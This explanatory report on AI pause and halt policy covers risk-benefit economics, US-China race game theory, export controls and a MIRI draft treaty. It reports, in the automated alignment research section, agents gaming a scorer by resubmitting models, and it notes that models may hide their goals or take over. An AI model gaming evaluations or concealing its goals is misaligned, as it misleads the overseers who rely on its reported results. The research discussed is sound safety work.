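Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10, which is more than v, so people should go ahead. At a 2% risk, g/δ is 5, which is less than v, so they should stop at once. Jones says he made up the risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

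As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to extra consumption, so v rises until they should stop. If doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should continue for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times higher, and they would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. But most economists think extra consumption loses its value faster than that. Under a common assumption that reflects this, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

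Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting for different benefits. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 2 or more, satisfaction cannot rise above a fixed limit, however wealthy people become.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
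| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If satisfaction has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger one because it directly offsets the lives at risk. Caring more about the future strengthens both effects. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, this concern lowers the acceptable risk to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it to 91% if AI halves them, because every later generation would also live longer.

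For the question of delay, the main weakness of Jones's analysis is that it compares taking the gamble now only with never taking it. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), in a post on *The AI Dilemma*, added the option of a pause and, after correcting an error in the code, found cases in which pausing was best. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, because only the first could end humanity.

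Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what lowering the risk would be worth in money. If s is the share of national income to spend on it, then:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times yearly consumption per person. Jones first assumes a 1% risk, and that spending 1% more would cut this risk by 0.01% of its size. The right side of the equation is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. In his full model, spending reduces risk more, and the result is spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Also counting as many future people as are now alive raises this to 29.5%.

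Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. But in a third of the simulations the best level was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of spending would reduce the risk, so the case for spending is much stronger than the case for any particular percentage.

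Delay is another way to trade benefits for safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Suppose AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth for a decade, as Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023. Starting a year late would leave incomes about 1.5% lower for ten years, a loss of roughly $13,000 per person. The delay would make up for that loss if it cut the risk by just 0.13 percentage points. The economic cost of waiting is therefore modest unless AI brings far faster growth, and the medical benefits lost by waiting matter more.

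### Does time buy safety?

All these models assume a rate at which safety improves, and that is the number people know least about. Amodei thinks a pause would have helped little in 2023, but that a year or two could now make a large difference. If a two-year pause halved a 10% risk, it would gain 5 points and lose about 1.5 to the delay. He also thinks time is running out, because within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those in July might be able to take over much of the internet.

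AI could make each year of delay more productive by doing some of the alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. They had about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each attempt and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

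Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people was lopsided. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. In a more realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment test, close to the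 72% scored by the version that Anthropic released.

All this worked because the agents could measure the problems. A capable model that hides its goals would give them no reliable score to improve. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. They expect that some dangerous behaviour will appear only in tasks lasting days, which would make alignment experiments slow. Capability research gets quicker feedback, so automation could speed it up more than safety research.

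Deciding which research is worth doing is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. With only 92 pairs, a model could reach 60% by guessing. Experts can be wrong too, but these results give little reason to let AI set the direction of safety research.

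*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Suppose two checks each have a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If the checks are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If copies of the same model designed both, the checks may share a blind spot, and the chance that both miss the flaw could be close to 10%. Reviewers may not notice. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, from which researchers often drew the wrong conclusions.

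The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks automating this research is very important, because there may be an enormous amount of work to do and human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI could safely do the work as well as the best human experts, it might accomplish during a short delay what would take people decades.

MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone can build advanced AI safely with today's methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the study of alignment to alchemy, because developers can produce striking results without a theory that explains them. They also think that the first serious failure could leave no chance to learn from it, and that tests on weaker systems help less than they seem to because those systems lack the ability to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares would like people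 with genetically enhanced intelligence to help solve the problem, which alone implies waiting for a generation to grow up.

At today's death rate, about 15% of the people now alive would die during a 20-year halt, and more would die as the population aged. Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain without a halt, so they would think it worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 10% cannot justify a 20-year halt by counting only people now alive, even if the halt removed the whole risk. They would need to count future generations too, or expect much smaller medical benefits from AI.

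### Stored-up progress

A pause could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If governments stopped large training runs but companies kept building chips and improving algorithms, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the same chips would achieve 27 times as much after three years. If the number of chips had also doubled each year, developers would have the equivalent of 216 times today's compute. Bostrom worries that such a leap would be riskier than steady progress, because society would have had no chance to learn from the systems in between.

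The risk added by the leap must be subtracted from the risk removed by the delay. If a year of research cuts the risk by 2 percentage points but the leap adds 1.5, the net reduction is 0.5 points, which is too little to justify the year's delay.

But without a pause, developers would have made the same progress sooner. Progress would also probably slow during a pause, because researchers could not test new ideas in large training runs and companies would have no new models to sell. Governments could spread out the leap by raising the limit gradually. Five threefold increases would use up the stored progress, and inspectors could test the new models after each one.

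A longer halt would be harder to enforce, because better algorithms would let more people build a forbidden model. If the number of chips needed kept falling threefold each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and two in ten years. The trend would probably slow well before then, but a halt lasting decades still could not rely only on limiting large training runs, so MIRI's draft also restricts chips and research into better algorithms.

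## Why can't one country or company slow down alone?

A government or company that slows down alone takes on all the disadvantages of waiting, but reduces the risk of AI takeover only slightly if its rivals carry on. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which each participant makes the best choice it can given what the others are doing, and all of them end up worse off. They report that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed superintelligence would arrive without him anyway.

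### Two versions of the race

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. A takeover is worth 0 to both, and winning the race safely is worth 100. Losing to the other state is worth 20, and racing with an even chance of winning is worth 60. If both hold back, each gets 70. Racing by either state or both brings a 10% chance of takeover, so every outcome that involves racing loses a tenth of its value. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning works for many others. In each cell, A's result comes first:

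| 10% risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 70, 70 | 18, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 90 instead of 70 if B holds back, and 54 instead of 18 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 54, when they could each have had 70 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the chance of takeover is 40%:

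| 40% risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 70, 70 | 12, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 12 | 36, 36 |

A now does better by holding back if B also holds back, though it should still race if B races. This change happens when the risk reaches 30%, which makes racing alone worth exactly 70.

That threshold depends on what people expect from restraint. Someone who thinks a pause would only postpone AI's benefits might value it at 95 rather than 70, and would then prefer mutual restraint at any risk above 5%. Both governments also have to believe that their own AI could escape control. An official who worries only about the other side's AI will still want to develop advanced AI first.

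Even if both governments believe the risk is 40%, each must be about 71% sure that the other will hold back before holding back is worthwhile. Holding back alone makes sense only if a second racer would greatly increase the risk. If the risk from one racer is 40%, the risk from two would have to exceed 80%.

### When would both sides keep a promise?

Suppose the two states agree to hold back. A state gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses L if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is d, cheating pays on average when (1 − d) × G is greater than d × L. Both states therefore have reason to keep the agreement only if:

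d > G/(G + L)

In the 10% table, a state that races secretly gets 90 instead of 70, so the gain from cheating (G) is 20. If the other state finds out and starts racing too, both get 54, so the loss from being caught (L) is 16. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must exceed 20/36, or about 56%. If sanctions take another 24 points from the cheater, L rises to 40 and the threshold falls to about 33%.

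If inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering a secret project each year, they have a 59% chance of finding it within four years, but only 36% within two. The risk of discovery also deters cheating only if other states can still punish the cheater, and sanctions may not matter much to a government that is a few weeks from building superintelligence.

In the 40% table, cheating loses 10 points even if nobody notices, so a government that believed in the risk would have no reason to cheat. It would still want inspections, because it couldn't be sure the other government believed in the risk too.

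### How racers trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up to win a race to build AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

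If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is:

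1 − µ/(en)

The risk depends on µ, which measures how much skill counts relative to cutting corners. If µ is at least en, the level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams, the risk is zero. Otherwise, the risk rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls as µ increases.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know more about one another. With µ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

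| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, cut safety to compensate. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. The second team then gains nothing by taking more risk. Halving enmity lowers the risk with five fully informed teams from 67% to 45%. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, the winner of a larger field is more likely to be a strong team that took few risks.

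The model leaves out agreements, so its result about information applies to them only to a limited extent. States may be safer knowing less about each other while they race, but if they want to stop, each needs to know whether the others have stopped. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

Today's race is closest to the version in which everyone knows everything, because public tests show roughly where each company stands. Companies also have unreleased models, though. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so the size of the American lead matters a good deal.

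### How long is the American lead?

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Other estimates are close to the first figure. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and 14 months. In 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

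The gap between US and Chinese AI models looks much smaller as a percentage than in months. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. But a few percent can represent many months. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 5% lower than OpenAI's newest model on Epoch AI's index, yet OpenAI's o3 had already beaten DeepSeek's score in April.

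The size of the American lead also depends on the test. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step hacking attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

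By December the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be widening. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models are ahead again, reports that Anthropic's best model scored 65 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scored 47. Part of the change came from harder tests that Artificial Analysis introduced in October. The same Chinese model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version of the index and twelfth on the new one.

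Companies release models only every few weeks or months, so estimating the US lead over China in months requires some guesswork about progress between releases. For this reason, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A reasonable central estimate is seven or eight months, which is too short for many of the delays that are optimal in Bostrom's timing model.

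American companies might be able to pause for longer than their lead over Chinese companies suggests, because some Chinese developers have relied on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American companies stopped making stronger models, Chinese companies could still catch up this way, but they would have to make further progress without American models to learn from.

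A single company has less time before its rivals catch up. On the index that 祁 cites, the best models from OpenAI and Google both scored 62, just behind Anthropic's 65. Amodei argues that one company can still influence the rest through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could spread practices that help companies recruit staff or win customers, but it is less likely to spread a slowdown, because a company that waits gives its rivals time to overtake it. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. An American law could slow every American company at once, but the race with China would continue.

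### The case for staying ahead

President Trump sees the need to win that race as a reason not to slow down. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, argued in 2025 that fears of a runaway AI had proved wrong, because the leading companies' models were converging in ability and none was pulling far ahead. He wanted the United States to win by making American chips and models the world's standard. If the risk of takeover is very low, racing to win is the sensible choice in the first table, and falling behind a hostile state is the greater danger. The argument gets weaker as the risk rises, because winning is worth much less if the winner may lose control of its AI.

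People who want the US to stay ahead of China disagree about selling it chips. Sacks favoured some sales, so that the Chinese company Huawei would not have the market to itself. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales help China develop better frontier models.

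Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A longer lead over China would let American companies slow down without losing it. It would also protect his company, Anthropic, from Chinese competitors, so he has a commercial interest in the controls.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule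 also covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

Computing power counts as significant if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in about four months, but would need over 40 years for a run on the scale of Grok 4. The rule allows useful AI work but makes the largest training runs impractical without a licence.

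Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American companies are exempt from the export requirement if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

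Chinese developers seem to expect the rule to have serious effects. Moonshot thinks losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American companies are also trying to stop others from distilling their models, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown comes from the rule.

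### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

Supporters can point to Moonshot's forecast as evidence that export controls gain time. The controls also let the United States offer to sell China more chips in return for inspections. And China would find it harder to break an agreement in secret if it could not make enough advanced chips itself.

But Chinese companies have found ways round earlier controls. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, although the controls were meant to stop Chinese manufacturers from making chips that advanced. Each new restriction gives China more reason to build its own supply chain, which would reduce what the United States could offer China and add to the number of factories inspectors have to watch.

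Controls may also make China less willing to talk. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 rules as a bet that diplomacy could contain an "intensifying cycle of retribution". In October 2025, soon after the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because the new control led to retaliation but also gave the United States something to trade.

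A larger gap also makes it harder to agree on terms. Chinese leaders might see a halt as a way to keep China permanently behind. American leaders might think China was getting the better deal, because the United States would be giving up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their proposal.

The *Racing to the Precipice* model shows how these effects could cancel out. With full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. Export controls may raise both the lead and enmity. If they increased the lead by 50% but doubled enmity, the leader would lower its safety level by a quarter.

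The United States would also have to use the extra time for safety. Trump's stated aim is to win, and a longer lead could simply make him more confident of winning. Controls are more likely to help an agreement if the United States also limits its own companies and tells China what it would have to do to get the controls relaxed.

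## How would a treaty halting superintelligence work?

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed plan for what the United States and China would each have to do. Scher and colleagues wrote its fifteen articles, with notes on their reasoning and on precedents from arms control. MIRI released the draft in November 2025, and it appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on AI safety.

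Members would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the working rules limit the size of training runs, the location of chips and the subjects of research, all of which inspectors can check. If someone trained a model above the limits without permission, the other members would assume the aim was superintelligence.

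### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to any new policy. A technical body would do the daily work, such as keeping a register of chips, reviewing training runs and deciding which research is off limits. Either government could veto the body's decisions. Other states could join the treaty, and the United States and China could give some of them seats on the council.

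*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave five of its council's 15 seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and had treaty members elect the other ten. Most council decisions needed only a majority. The later version gives the power to the two states that any workable treaty would need. That should make decisions faster, but other members would have little say over rules that bind their own companies and universities.

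Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it follow the treaty's rules without signing. Taiwan already does this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, letting international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States.

The vetoes could be a problem if the limits have to change quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a training limit at once, but the old limit would return after 30 days unless both governments approved the change. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable AI within the same limit, so either government could weaken the treaty by refusing to lower the limit.

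### Limits on training

The draft leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted, monitors those up to 10²⁴ and bans larger ones, apart from any exemptions for narrow AI. Developers would have to estimate a monitored run's total computation before American and Chinese inspectors approved it. The technical body could stop the run later if the model showed worrying abilities.

Further training of existing models has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall published weights, but they can prevent large upgrades. The limit applies to each training run, so a developer could split a large upgrade into several smaller runs. Negotiators would have to decide whether runs on the same model count together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious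 series of runs, but only if each run used more than 10²² FLOP.

Ideally, a treaty would limit what a model can do, but developers can measure that only after training the model, which may be too late. They can calculate the amount of computation in advance, although it is only loosely related to the model's abilities. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and calls the choice of 10²⁴ FLOP as the limit a gamble. A training run of that size cost about a million dollars in 2025. MIRI chose a low limit because the dangerous level is unknown and reaching it could be disastrous.

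### Limits on chips

A limit on training would do little if people could train in secret. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more memory, would therefore have to be in a facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. The table shows why finding large clusters is most urgent. Its figures are based on 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as the H100 speed used earlier, and on chips running at half their top speed.

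| H100s in a cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

The main text of the draft gives members only 120 days to bring all these clusters into declared facilities, but the timetable in its appendix allows two years for the smallest. The longer period seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be easy to find, but think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Most AI chips are in large data centres, which would limit the effect of the delay.

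The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could buy them fairly freely, while non-members would normally get none, which would give states a reason to join. The council could cap yearly production so that no state built up enough chips for a quick breakout.

Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the world's AI chips. A state that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure, giving other states far longer to stop it. But people would lose the use of existing AI. The draft treaty keeps the chips, which leaves less time to stop a violator, so it depends heavily on inspections.

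### Why restrict research as well?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the computation used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. A limit on training would stop that growth, but algorithms would keep improving. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, the time before a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today takes only 10²² is:

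t = ln(100)/ln(r)

If r is 3, as the MIRI draft assumes, this is about 4.2 years. Anyone could then train such a model in a week on 16 chips without permission. After ten years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP today, which is over a hundred times the computation used for Grok 4.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Inspectors might anticipate steady progress and lower the limits in time, but they would have little warning of another such jump. A quite different approach to AI might not need specialised chips.

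The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI;
- ways to spread training across many sites or avoid the limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which could continue under supervision. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Each government would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations.

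Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was produced, even by a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this violates free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A more encouraging precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

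AI would be harder to keep secret than the atomic bomb because so many people already know the basics. About 4.8 million people have taken Andrew Ng's machine learning course. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. Governments could plausibly track that many people and offer them other work. A few researchers trying out a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find, according to the draft's notes.

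### How fast are the limits wearing away?

The threefold estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of data. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares figures from Epoch AI, Amodei and a study of prices, all between three- and fourfold a year. The International AI Safety Report gives a range of two- to sixfold.

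More recent data point to faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computation. The yearly improvement ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, tracked the smallest training run that had reached each of a range of scores on a combined benchmark. The computation needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Scher's best guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between twofold and 200-fold.

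| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold | 2 years |
| Scher's best guess | 20-fold | 1.5 years |
| Scher's weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

Critics in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that the estimated fall in the computation needed ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, depending on the score. Newer models may also do well partly because developers have tuned them to benchmarks or trained them on the questions. Even so, one critic expected the computation needed for a particular score to fall about 13-fold between September 2025 and September 2026. An estimate of only threefold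 a year seems to have little support as a measure of how quickly models using less computation catch up.

Matching existing models is easier than building more capable ones, however. Once a company has built a strong model, others know that it is possible and can distil smaller models from it. Scher's figures therefore suggest how soon a legal training run could match the best existing models. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation as the draft would allow. If algorithms became 20 times more efficient each year, a legal run could match it about two years after its release. At a threefold yearly improvement, that would take nearly six years. But this would only give more people access to abilities that already exist. Superintelligence would require new abilities, and the slower estimates are probably a better guide to how quickly better algorithms would produce them.

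*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to think that a research ban could work. It attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If only a few discoveries matter, a ban can be fairly narrow, but missing one of them could be disastrous. The gains were also much smaller for small training runs, perhaps 20-fold over a decade for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, but this is not very reassuring because 16 H100s can do that much computation in under a second.

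Better data may be harder to control than better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms. The draft's list of frontier methods includes choosing and generating data, so monitored runs could not use new techniques for doing either. But a company can also improve its data by paying doctors to write thousands of worked diagnoses, which doesn't look like AI research.

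### The 2023 alternative: lower the limit every year

Governments could leave research unrestricted and keep lowering the limit on training compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed such a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It has the same ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, but regulation starts at 10²¹. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti and Wasil expect to fall as algorithms improve. Members would also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the treaty.

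This would spare governments the job of policing ideas, but it would not work for long. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the ban's threshold would have to fall to 10²² FLOP within about four years to stay equally strict. Small laboratories can reach that in a week. A few years later, governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable even if it were possible.

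Miotti's treaty is stricter about existing models because it bans possessing and using any system above the limit, as well as developing one. In 2023 this would have meant switching off GPT-4. Today it would ban most of the best general-purpose models, including some that people have already downloaded. The MIRI draft lacks that extra safety but keeps the benefits of current AI, and governments would probably find it much easier to win public support for it.

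### Building the treaty up, and ending it

Scher and colleagues do not expect the United States and China to adopt all this at once. They describe six possible stages:

1. The two presidents promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as starting a cyberattack on power grids or hospitals. Each country begins tracking its own chips.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems once a year, and give notice of large training runs.
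3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on jobs and the balance of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The stages have no dates. Each of the early ones would be useful even if the next never came, and the second could give both sides practice with real information before they had to rely on it. But AI would keep advancing until the fourth stage. MIRI assumed the treaty would take effect one to two years after publication, or between November 2026 and November 2027.

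The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They suggest these conditions for lifting the limits: a record of solving alignment problems over several years; agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence; strong protection against misuse; and a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop more capable AI. Governments might add their own conditions, for example on unemployment.

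Researchers seem unlikely to meet the first two conditions with today's models alone, given Yudkowsky and Soares' doubts about tests on weaker systems. The monitored project could build slightly stronger systems and test the methods on each, but this would bring back some of the danger that the halt was meant to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares would then disagree with Amodei mostly about when to start and who should be in charge.

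Some alignment research would be easy to continue. Each attempt in Anthropic's automated experiments used thousands of times less computation than the amount that would require approval. Other work would conflict with the research ban, because a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. The technical body would have to judge such cases one by one.

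The United States and China would both have to agree to end the halt, so either could prolong it. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt might fail before alignment is solved. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

### Would it still be enough at the end of 2026?

When Scher and colleagues published the draft treaty in the July 2026 proceedings, they still described it in the abstract as technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. Three developments now put the claim of sufficiency in doubt.

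If algorithms have become three times as efficient in the year since MIRI released the draft treaty, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can now achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ then, a little less than DeepSeek-R1 used. If they have become 20 times as efficient, the equivalent is 2 × 10²⁵. Neither seems close to superintelligence, so the limit was low enough to leave a buffer for a year of better algorithms.

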